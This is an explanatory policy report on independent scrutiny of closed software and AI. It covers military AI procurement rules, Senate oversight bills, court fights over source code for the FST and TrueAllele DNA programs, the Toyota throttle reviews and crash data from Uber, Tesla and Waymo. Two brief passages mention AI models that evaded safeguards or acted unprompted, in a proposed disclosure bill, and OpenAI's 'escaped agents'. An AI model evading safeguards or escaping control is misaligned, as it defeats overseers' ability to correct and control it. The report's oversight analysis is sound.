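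Wood and Hamilton propose that the United States and its NATO allies start the reviews earlier, by placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies during development. An adviser working with the drone's developers could notice in the first month that all the tanks in the training data were photographed in summer. This might save time and would give the government an early view of a closed product. But the company would decide whether to take the advice, and the proposal explicitly adds no oversight. A supplier with something to hide would have little reason to cooperate. The advisers would therefore be useful alongside independent tests but a poor substitute for them.

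### Keeping the ability to test suppliers' claims

In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence published *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), a broader rule than Directive 3000.09. It applies to AI across the ministry, not only to weapons, so it can cover software that recommends targets or sorts intelligence. Parts of the ministry must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and project teams must manage safety and ethical risks throughout a system's life. As a party to Additional Protocol I, Britain must also review its new weapons.

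JSP 936 is so broad that officials, who must assess everything from a payroll tool to a missile, may treat the assessment as a form to fill in. It also has the same weakness as the American directive, which is that it is an internal rule, so the ministry can impose it on a supplier only through a contract. A British project team that cannot see how a model was trained must still manage risks that it may be unable to measure.

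In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue that states need to be able to test suppliers' claims themselves. They base this on states' legal obligations and the policies many have adopted on military AI. An army cannot responsibly promise that a weapon is reliable if its only evidence is the manufacturer's word. The argument applies to US allies and small states as well as to the Pentagon, though a small state may have to share a test centre.

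Most of this work has to happen before the sale. Goussac and Boulanin want buyers to turn principles such as reliability into requirements that a tester can check, with acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols. The contract should state what the supplier must deliver and prove. They also want governments to publish what they expect, so that a start-up can design for it from the start. For the drone, the requirements could include a maximum rate of false identifications in each kind of terrain and a record of where the training pictures came from.

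Goussac and Boulanin based the report on documents, interviews and a closed workshop, and they acknowledge that outsiders find it hard to establish how states carry out their commitments. The report therefore gives good reasons for independent testing but little evidence about which states do it well. It is also more optimistic than recent American experience supports. Goussac and Boulanin see faster procurement as a chance to build better checks into each step, but the Pentagon cut its central test office in the same period that it sped up procurement. A state that dismisses its testers can end up relying on the supplier to show that a system meets its requirements, even if those requirements are excellent.

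### What Congress might require

Two proposals in the Senate would turn some of this into law. The Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 on June 10, 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing senior review into statute, so a defence secretary could no longer abolish it with a new directive. The military would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind a system's target selection, and a central repository would collect failures and near misses.

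The draft would also make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that the systems work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress gives the office the duty without the money, the result will be more of the paperwork Hegseth complains about and few extra tests.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed a separate bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, that focuses on the companies. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would apply mainly to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to disclose who has access to their models' weights and training, any theft or sabotage, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted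 without a prompt.

| Duty in the Banks-Gillibrand bill | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon issues the reporting rules | 180 days |
| A company certifies that its information is still accurate and complete | At least every 90 days |
| A company reports a national security incident, such as stolen weights | 72 hours after discovery |
| A company reports a material vulnerability or worrying model behaviour | Seven days after finding that it is material |

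In the dispute over Claude, a list of who could alter its training would have been a better starting point than a four-page risk assessment. But the bill would mostly give the Pentagon documents that the supplier writes. The duties Vincent describes do not include letting the Pentagon examine the weights or run its own tests, so it would still have to negotiate for both. The seven-day limit also leaves a company some discretion, because the seven days start only when the company concludes that a problem is material. A small firm that makes the recognition software for a drone could also easily stay below $100 million.

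Banks and Gillibrand had put the bill forward by early October 2026. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The UN decision of November 2026

The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that governments meeting in Geneva decided on November 21 to begin work on international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write a draft. The governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also opposed binding rules.

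Negotiators also have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service noted in March. If they adopt something like the American definition, it will not cover a platform that proposes a thousand targets for people to approve. In the meantime, states' existing duties still apply, including Article 36 for those that accepted it.

Verification will be difficult even if the experts agree on a text. Inspectors can count missiles and measure a chemical plant. But if they found that the tank-hunting drone attacked only targets an operator had selected, its owner could change that with a software update after they left. To detect the change, inspectors would need continuing access to the software or to records of its use, which few armies currently give even to their own testers.

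## When courts opened the source code: DNA software and Toyota's throttle

Military testers seldom see a supplier's source code, but courts and safety agencies have sometimes obtained it. In New York, an expert working for a defendant read the code of a program that linked suspects to DNA samples. Two teams of engineers, one working for the US government and one for people suing Toyota, read the code that controlled the throttle in Toyota's cars. People had written every rule in these conventional programs, so a patient reader could find a rule and say what it did, which nobody can yet do with a trained model.

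### How the New York program weighed DNA

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) in 2010. Its crime laboratory used the program on samples containing DNA from several people, such as a swab from a gun that many people had touched. These samples are hard to interpret because they may hold very little DNA from each person, some of it can go undetected, and stray fragments can get in.

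FST examined 15 places in the DNA, called loci, where people commonly differ. Each person has two variants, or alleles, at each locus. For every locus the program calculated a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(readings, if the suspect contributed) / P(readings, if an unrelated person contributed instead)

Suppose the laboratory's readings at one locus have a probability of 0.8 if the suspect contributed and 0.1 if a stranger did. The ratio is 8, which supports the suspect being a contributor. A second locus gives 5. At a third, the suspect has an allele that does not appear in the sample, and the ratio is 0.1. FST multiplied the ratios, so the result would be 8 × 5 × 0.1 = 4. The laboratory called any result from 1 to 10 "limited support" for the prosecution's version. Without the third locus, the result would be 40, or "moderate support".

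In a federal gun case, police found two guns in the apartment where Kevin Johnson was staying. FST produced a ratio of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other, according to Route Fifty's *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence* (2017). The article makes a common mistake when it describes the first gun as 156 times more likely than not to carry Johnson's DNA. The ratio means the DNA readings were 156 times more probable if Johnson had contributed than if an unrelated person had. If the other evidence gave only a one in 1,000 chance that he had touched the gun, a ratio of 156 would raise that chance to about 13.5 percent.

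### The step the laboratory had not disclosed

For more than five years the laboratory refused to let defence experts review FST, even under a protective order, a court order limiting who may see confidential material and how they may use it. In July 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ruled in Johnson's case that the code was relevant, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. She was the first judge to make the laboratory hand it over.

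Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer working for the defence, found a function in the code that neither the laboratory's sworn testimony nor its published articles had described. At each locus, the function added up the frequencies of the sample's alleles in each of four population groups. If the total for any group reached 0.97, FST ignored the locus. For example, frequencies of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.23 add up to 0.98, so FST would drop that locus whether it helped the suspect or the prosecution.

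The laboratory had added the function in 2011, soon after it began using FST. The totals sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for true frequencies, and dropping the locus avoided the problem but did not fix its cause. The laboratory did not report the change to the state commission that had approved the program. Eugene Lien, an assistant director, said in a June 2017 affidavit that the change "did not affect the methodology of the program" and so did not have to go to the commission.

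Caproni lifted the protective order in October 2017 at the request of ProPublica, a news organization, which then published the code, allowing researchers to test Lien's claim. For *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019), Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues ran FST with and without the function on the 439 samples from the laboratory's validation study. The function dropped data in 104 of them (24 percent), which makes Lien's claim hard to defend.

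But the 24 percent figure is not an error rate. The researchers compared 40 of the affected samples with 700 people who had not contributed to them, making 28,000 comparisons. FST wrongly pointed towards a non-contributor in 23 comparisons with the function and the same number without it. The function did make some errors worse, because nine of the 23 wrong results rated at least "moderate support" with it, compared with five without it. Matthews and colleagues, who included Adams, found no evidence that the laboratory had meant to disadvantage defendants.

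The laboratory phased FST out after using it in about 1,350 criminal investigations. A New Jersey court later wrote that the review had shown the program to be unreliable, which is a stronger conclusion than these figures support. They do show that the laboratory changed the program after it was approved, and that nobody outside the laboratory could tell for more than five years.

Adams found the function by reading the code, and the researchers measured its effect with query testing. Defence teams could not have run those tests earlier, because the laboratory had withheld the working program as well as the code. Without the code, they also would not have known which two versions to compare.

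### New Jersey v. Pickett

The New Jersey case concerned TrueAllele, a similar program from Cybergenetics, a private company in Pittsburgh. Police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd in April 2017, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. The officers chased and arrested Corey Pickett and another man, and found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. Ordinary DNA analysis linked Pickett to the mask, but the samples from the gun were too complex for that method. TrueAllele linked him to the gun as well.

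Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified for the prosecution at a hearing on whether the program was reliable enough for a trial. The defence asked for the source code before cross-examining him. Perlin replied that the code was a trade secret, that at least ten other groups had developed similar software, and that competitors would pay for it. He also said the defence did not need it, because the company had published its methods, let people test the program online, and could cite more than 30 validation studies. He estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read all 170,000 lines.

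The commercial argument is a good reason not to publish the code. The argument about length is weaker, because it depends on a single reader giving every line equal attention. At Perlin's pace, Toyota's software would have taken 14 years to read, but NASA's engineers analysed it during a ten-month study.

The company and the prosecution were willing to allow some inspection, and the dispute was largely about its terms. *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2021) describes those terms in detail.

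| | Cybergenetics' first offer | The defence's proposed order |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | Stand-alone, at a time and place the company chose, with a supervisor and video recording | Stand-alone, supplied by the company |
| Notes | By hand, and the expert must give them to the company | Notes, extracts and screenshots of relevant lines |
| Running the code | Not possible | The expert may use the necessary software |
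| Excluded experts | Anyone with a commercial, research or employment interest in a competing product | Anyone who develops a competing product or has a commercial or employment interest in one |
| Penalty for a breach | The expert accepts all liability, including an automatic $1 million | Civil and criminal sanctions |

Cybergenetics later let the expert keep the notes but held to most of the other terms. Adams, whom Pickett's lawyers had also hired, objected that he could not inspect the program rigorously without running it, or consult biologists and statisticians without email. He doubted that any expert would accept the liability. In June 2020 the trial judge refused to order anything more.

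The appeals court reversed that decision in February 2021, writing that hiding the source code "is not the answer." At the time, New Jersey courts admitted new scientific evidence in criminal cases only if the relevant scientific community generally accepted the method. The judges counted computer science as one of the relevant fields, so they wanted to know both whether the published method was sound and whether the program carried it out correctly, and the code was directly relevant to the second question. They also pointed out that a breathalyser manufacturer had to disclose its code in an earlier New Jersey case, and that outside reviewers found significant errors in it. They reasoned that trade-secret law protects a company from its competitors and was never meant to keep relevant evidence from a defendant.

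To get the code under this ruling, a defendant must first show a particular need for it. The judge then weighs whether the request has a rational basis (including expert support), how specific it is, how a protective order could safeguard the company, and anything else special to the case. Pickett met that test, which entitled him to both the code and the development records, including test results, bug reports and change logs. These records may be as useful as the code. For example, a reviewer with a change log that recorded FST's 2011 modification would have known where to look.

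The court did not find any fault in TrueAllele. Outside experts had told it that reviewers found at least 13 coding faults in STRmix, a competing program, and that one affected 60 criminal cases. STRmix (2021) responded that several of the briefs contained incorrect information about its product. FST is the safer example because anyone can read its published code.

### Whether validation studies are enough

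New Jersey's attorney general argued that Perlin's testimony, the validation studies and rulings from other states gave the courts enough evidence without the code. In a validation study, a laboratory mixes DNA from known people and checks whether the program identifies them. A Pennsylvania court had accepted in 2012 that scientists can validate a computerized process this way even if its source code is secret, and later courts followed that ruling. Criminal Legal News reported that the New Jersey judges thought those courts had built a "house of cards" by repeating the reasoning without examining it.

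The Pennsylvania reasoning is partly sound. Like the hospitals' tests of the sepsis alarm, a validation study measures how often a program makes mistakes, and it can catch errors whose causes nobody has thought of. If New York's laboratory had rerun its 439 samples after changing FST, it would have seen that the results had changed.

It had not done so before returning the program to use, as far as the public record shows, and this is the main weakness of the argument. A study validates one version of a program. In Pickett's case, the version of TrueAllele used was newer than every study the prosecution cited, according to Upturn, a technology policy group that submitted a brief. Experts also told the court that 35 of 36 studies involved current or former employees of Cybergenetics or law enforcement agencies. The studies may still be right, but a company has little reason to design a test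 that its product might fail.

Programs can also behave quite differently on nearly identical inputs. FST kept a locus with a total of 0.969 and dropped one with 0.971. A tester could run hundreds of samples on one side of the cutoff between them without learning how FST treated samples on the other.

Likelihood ratios are also hard to check because there is no true value to compare them with. A laboratory knows whose DNA it put into a mixture, but not whether the correct ratio is 156 or 40. It can check the ratios only roughly. When a program calculates them correctly, their average over people who did not contribute is 1, so no more than one in 1,000 of these people can get a ratio of 1,000 or higher. The New York study compared its 439 samples with 1,246 non-contributors, for up to about 547,000 comparisons, which is plenty to check a ratio of 1,000. To check the ratio of 66 million in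 Johnson's case, the laboratory would have needed roughly 200 million independent comparisons with no ratio that high. For very large ratios, courts therefore depend on the model's assumptions and on whether the programmers implemented them correctly. A code review can help check the implementation.

### Two reviews of Toyota's throttle

By 2011 Toyota had recalled nearly 8 million vehicles in the United States because accelerator pedals could stick or get trapped under floor mats. Some people also suspected the electronics. In these cars, sensors read the pedal's position and a computer opens the throttle, so a software fault could in principle make the car speed up on its own.

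At Congress's request, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked NASA to investigate, and NASA's engineers found no electronic cause. Michael Barr, a specialist in embedded software, which runs inside machines, later led a second review for people suing Toyota. He presented his conclusions in *Bookout v. Toyota*, a 2013 case about a fatal Camry crash. *Toyota Case* (Yoshida, 2013) reports that, of several hundred such cases, this was the first in which a jury heard extensive testimony from embedded-systems experts.

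| | NASA, for the government | Barr's team, for the plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Vehicles, circuits and more than 280,000 lines of code | Source code and related documents |
| Time | A ten-month study | More than 20 months |
| Methods | Code analysis, hardware tests, exposing cars to electromagnetic radiation | Two rounds of code review and expert reports, with vehicle tests of possible faults |
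| Main finding | No evidence of an electronic cause of large unintended accelerations | A single error in memory could stop a task and disable safeguards |
| What the public got | A report with many passages blacked out | Redacted testimony and edited slides |

Barr theorised that a bit flip, in which one digit in the computer's memory changes from 0 to 1 or back, could leave the throttle open. The engine computer ran many small programs, called tasks, and the wrong flip could stop the one that monitored the accelerator pedal. Some of the safeguards depended on the same task. In one test with the task stopped, a car with its cruise control set to 68 miles per hour went past 90, and no safeguard acted for 30 seconds. Barr also found thousands of global variables, which make a program's behaviour hard to predict because many parts of the program can change them, according to Safety Research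 & Strategies (2013), a vehicle safety consultancy.

The jury found against Toyota, which then settled. But a civil jury decides only what is more likely than not, and some engineers were not persuaded. In *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list thought Barr had made a convincing case that the code was poor but doubted that it caused the crash. He wrote that the car's recorder showed the driver pressing the accelerator and not the brake. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) argued that the testimony about the stopped task did not withstand technical scrutiny. Its author's company had worked for several carmakers, but only after he reviewed the trial materials.

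The two reviews conflict less than their headlines suggest, because NASA looked for a cause of many reported incidents, while Barr looked for defects that could cause one. A program can contain a dangerous defect that has never hurt anyone. Michael Kirsch, a principal engineer at NASA, said that NASA "found no evidence" of an electronic cause, Automotive Fleet reported. The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, went further and said that "there is no electronic-based cause", according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Ten months of work on a rare fault could support Kirsch's statement, but it could hardly rule out an electronic cause, as LaHood did.

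Time probably mattered too. NASA's engineers had to cover circuits, mechanical parts and radiation as well as code, while Barr's team could concentrate on software for twice as long. Barr had already read NASA's public report when the lawyers hired him, so he could build on its work. Unlike NASA, he was working for the plaintiffs, who paid him to find defects. That gave him a reason to search thoroughly, but also to interpret doubtful findings against Toyota.

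Neither team could establish from the code alone what had happened in the Camry. A bit flip may leave no trace after the computer restarts. Investigators need reliable data from the car itself to distinguish a bit flip from a driver pressing the wrong pedal.

### What secure review costs

In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr describes a team of seven engineers who worked in a secure room in Maryland from January 2012. Safety Research & Strategies describes the room as about the size of a hotel room, with five cubicles and security guards. Visitors could not take paper in or out or wear belts or watches. Barr still wrote an 800-page report there, so strict security does not have to prevent a serious review if the experts have enough time and suitable tools.

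Few defendants could pay for such a review. If all seven engineers had worked full time for 20 months, they would have put in nearly 12 years of labour. They may well have worked less, but even a fraction of that would be far beyond a public defender's budget. The Toyota plaintiffs could spread the expense over hundreds of lawsuits, but a person accused of a single shooting cannot, and the state's laboratory has no reason to help.

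Negotiating a protective order also takes time. Perlin finished his initial testimony in April 2019. Lawyers postponed oral argument on the code at least seven times while they tried to agree on an order, and the appeals court ruled 22 months after the testimony.

Protective orders probably do the most harm to people outside the case. Caproni's order barred Johnson's lawyers and Adams from discussing what they had found. Other defendants could not use the discovery until she lifted the order 15 months later, although FST had contributed to the evidence against them. The same experts may therefore have to find the same fault again in another case. Adams had inspected both FST and STRmix under federal protective orders, according to the *Declaration of Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews* (2021).

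A better order would keep the code secret but let the expert report a serious fault to other courts and to whoever approved the program. The supplier could first remove from the report any lines that a competitor might copy. That would have worked for FST, since Adams could have explained the 0.97 rule in two sentences. FST's code was probably also easier to unseal than TrueAllele's would be, because a city laboratory had less business to lose.

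Secrecy can also undermine a government's review. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outside experts to determine how it and NASA had reached their conclusions. In April 2011, the agency released a second version of NASA's report with fewer redactions. Belt (2012), in *A Detailed Electronic Mechanism for Sudden Unintended Acceleration*, noted that substantial parts were still hidden, but that he could read some of them by copying the text into a Word document, so the redactions did not reliably protect Toyota.

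### How far this carries to trained models

Adams could point to the line of code that compared a total with 0.97. A trained model might learn to disregard part of a sample in much the same way, but the rule would be spread over many weights instead of written in one line. An expert who read those weights for eight and a half years would learn very little. The expert would have to run the model on many inputs and study its internal activations, so a stand-alone computer and a pencil would be useless. A review room for a large model would need powerful hardware and the supplier's software, which makes inspection even more expensive.

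Like FST's developers, AI developers change their models after testing them, and a record of each version would help an auditor as much as FST's change log would have helped Adams. Most AI products also contain ordinary code. In a targeting platform, a written rule may determine which detections reach the officer or when to display a warning about old imagery. An expert could read that rule just as Adams read FST's, even if nobody could explain the recognition model. Knowing the model's training data and labels would probably help more than reading its code, as it did with the sepsis alarm.

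A judge can order the disclosure of source code only when there is a case and a party willing to fight for it. Some regulators can demand code without a lawsuit. Johnson and Pickett won orders for source code because prosecutors wanted to use a program's output in open court. An army doesn't need to present a program's output in court to choose a target.

### Proposed Federal Rule 707

US courts have tried to write a general rule for evidence produced by AI. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 already requires expert witnesses to use reliable methods, including when they rely on AI. It does not clearly apply when a witness with no expertise, such as a police employee who only ran a facial recognition program, presents the output. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, gives the example of an officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. No rule squarely prevents this,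 according to the abstract in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026).

In August 2025, the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a draft of Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's standards to machine-generated evidence. The committee received more than 70 written comments. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters objected that the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

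In May 2026 the committee, whose members include Judge Caproni, revised the draft but did not send it forward. The new text, in Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), refers to artificial intelligence instead. Someone offering AI output would ordinarily have to bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, and notify the other side in advance. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider whether the opponent and independent evaluators can get access to the system. If nobody can explain how a model reached its result, the judge should usually exclude that result unless an expert can describe the model's training and show, for example through validation studies, that the model rarely errs.

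This is a sensible way to treat trained models, because good testing can make up for some technical opacity. But the draft does not require anyone to hand over code, weights or training data. It would not have helped Johnson or Pickett much, because prosecutors presented FST and TrueAllele through experts, whose testimony existing rules already covered. Both men needed an order to disclose the code, but Rule 707 governs what a jury may hear. The rule's note might still push suppliers to grant access if they learn that courts will otherwise reject their products' results.

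The rule may never take effect. The committee's parent body also declined to advance it in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to ask technical experts whether courts need the rule. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The states have not agreed on their own solution, so for now a defendant's access to a closed program depends largely on the judge and on what the defence can afford.

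## Who gets the data after a crash: Uber, Tesla and Waymo

Neither team that read Toyota's throttle software could say what had happened inside the crashed Camry, because the car had recorded too little. Cars with automated driving record much more, including what their sensors detected and how the software responded. But the manufacturer usually holds these recordings, and often only its engineers can readily decode them. A US federal safety board got such data from Uber with the company's cooperation, but the victims of a Tesla crash had to sue for it. The public knows Waymo's safety record mostly from figures the company publishes.

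### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's own records. The table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

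| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | No prediction | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Nowhere | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere | Continued |
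| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, though partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Detected an emergency and held off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. A more serious flaw was that it discarded an object's tracking history whenever the classification changed. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but after each change the software treated her as a new object with no past movement. Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the more precise final report, the software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk,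 but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

Uber had also restricted emergency braking. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator during that second. After that, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not to make an unavoidable one less severe.

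The records show that the car could have stopped before hitting Herzberg. At 3.9 seconds before impact it was about 243 feet away, travelling at 44.8 miles per hour. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the car would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach that rate. Even so, if it had started braking then, it would have stopped in about 140 feet. The sensors had detected her in time, and the brakes were good enough, but the software did not predict that she would enter the car's lane.

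The operator could probably have prevented the crash too. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one and rarely checked the cabin video that would have shown the phone use.

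### How the NTSB got the records

The law lets the NTSB inspect an accident site, examine records, test vehicle parts, and subpoena witnesses and documents. A federal court can enforce the subpoenas. In this case, Uber supplied a comprehensive dataset covering the car's preparation and its 39 minutes on public roads. It also played back the sensor data from before the crash at the investigators' request.

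Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were parties to the investigation. Under the NTSB's party system, companies provide engineers who know the product, but the NTSB does the final analysis itself. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers, or release information about the investigation without permission. In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from an inquiry into a fatal crash in California for publishing information too early. By comparison, OpenAI could redact non-public material from the outside researchers' report on its escaped agents.

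The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and federal law bars people suing for damages from using its report as evidence. This rule probably makes companies more willing to explain their mistakes, but it also means injured people have to prove their case by other means.

The investigation still depended heavily on Uber, whose data and playback showed what the software had done. But the NTSB could compare parts of Uber's account with Volvo's factory-fitted recorders, the operator's phone records and video from inside the car. Uber's engineers explained that the software erased an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object. Investigators could then identify this design as dangerous without interpreting a neural network to find out why the perception software mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle.

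The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. It asked NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, to require safety assessments from companies testing self-driving cars, and criticized Arizona for having no process for approving tests based on their safety. Uber changed its software to keep the tracking history and to brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable. Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, though a fix designed after a crash should be expected to handle that crash.

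### Tesla's missing snapshot

On April 25, 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour while reaching for a phone he had dropped. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. The car hit a parked vehicle, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally compiles a "snapshot", a package of data that engineers can turn into a video of what the car detected and did. The car sends the snapshot to Tesla, which splits it into files stored across its servers. The victims' lawyers asked for the crash data and video in May 2023. Tesla supplied some video and logs but said it had never received the snapshot.

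In August 2024 the lawyers obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. A self-described hacker working for the victims then found the data while at a Starbucks, according to Thadani and Siddiqui's Washington Post article *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. He searched a forensic copy of the contents of the car's Autopilot unit and found the data within minutes, according to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*. The files also showed that the car had sent the snapshot to Tesla after the crash.

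The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) sets out the two sides' accounts of why Tesla had not produced the snapshot. The victims' lawyers said that someone at Tesla had tried to delete it from the servers, that the company had persuaded a police investigator not to request it, and that Tesla had later tried to overwrite the copy in the car. Tesla said that it had searched its index by the two identifiers it normally used, found nothing, and reasonably concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. It conceded that this was, at worst, a negligent oversight.

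Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but didn't find enough evidence that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy anything. She ordered the company to pay the other side's costs of recovering and analysing the data, but refused to punish it by ruling against it on the whole case or on whether Autopilot was defective. This was a reasonable remedy for the victims, because they had the evidence three months before the trial. It may do little to make other manufacturers search harder, because the recovery costs are small compared with what a company can lose at trial.

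It made little practical difference to the victims whether Tesla had hidden the data or failed to find it. They obtained the snapshot more than five years after the crash, and only because the police had kept the computers. At the time, Teslas routinely marked the car's copy of a snapshot for deletion after uploading it. The lawyers said the logs would show that the radar had detected the parked vehicle from more than 350 feet away, almost four seconds before impact at 62 miles per hour.

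### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury held McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It valued the losses at $129 million, according to the Expert Institute, so Tesla's share came to $42.57 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled, and Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

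In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla argued that the missing data had unfairly turned the jury against it (Tesla, 2025). Bloom had ruled that Tesla's handling of the data could not justify punitive damages, but she let the victims' lawyers argue that it suggested the company knew Autopilot was defective. Tesla's objection has some force, since a bad search of its servers in 2023 could not have made the car more dangerous in 2019. Still, a jury may reasonably ask why a company failed to produce evidence about its own product.

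Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports the company, lists the case as pending. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

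### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes a running comparison of its crash rate with that of human drivers. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

In its published method, Waymo divides its crashes by its driverless miles and compares that rate with a human rate for the same areas. Its own crash counts come from the reports it files with NHTSA, and the human rate comes from police records and official traffic estimates. Waymo weights the human rate toward the places where its cars drive most. It also adds injury crashes that weren't reported to the police to the human count, using a federal estimate that about 32 percent go unreported.

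Outsiders can test how much these choices matter. If the 82 percent figure includes the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's rate is 18 percent of the corrected human rate. Without the correction, the human rate would be 68 percent as high, and Waymo's rate would be 18/68, or about 26 percent, of the human rate. The reduction would still be very large, at about 74 percent.

Waymo lets people download its crash list and mileage totals, and they can match the crashes to NHTSA's public database. They mostly have to trust the company on how many miles its cars drove and where, and they cannot see near misses or the sensor recordings that would explain a particular crash. There is too little data for a firm comparison of deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so 270 million miles of ordinary driving would produce only about three deaths.

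### What the averages missed

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Campbell's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reported that another had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. The incursions had continued despite an earlier restriction and the steps Waymo took after similar incidents in May, and the DMV called them an imminent hazard.

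Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted, so none of this would have added an injury crash to its comparison. The favourable average and the DMV's order can both be justified, because construction closures account for a tiny share of all miles and a car can be much safer than a human driver on ordinary streets while endangering a road crew.

The DMV did not need Waymo's source code to decide, and unlike the NTSB, it could change the company's permit. Waymo has to show that it has fixed the problem before its cars may return to the state's freeways. Waymo also stopped freeway rides elsewhere, which it had offered in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). But the order did not become public until November 17, so for six days passengers and road workers could not have known about it.

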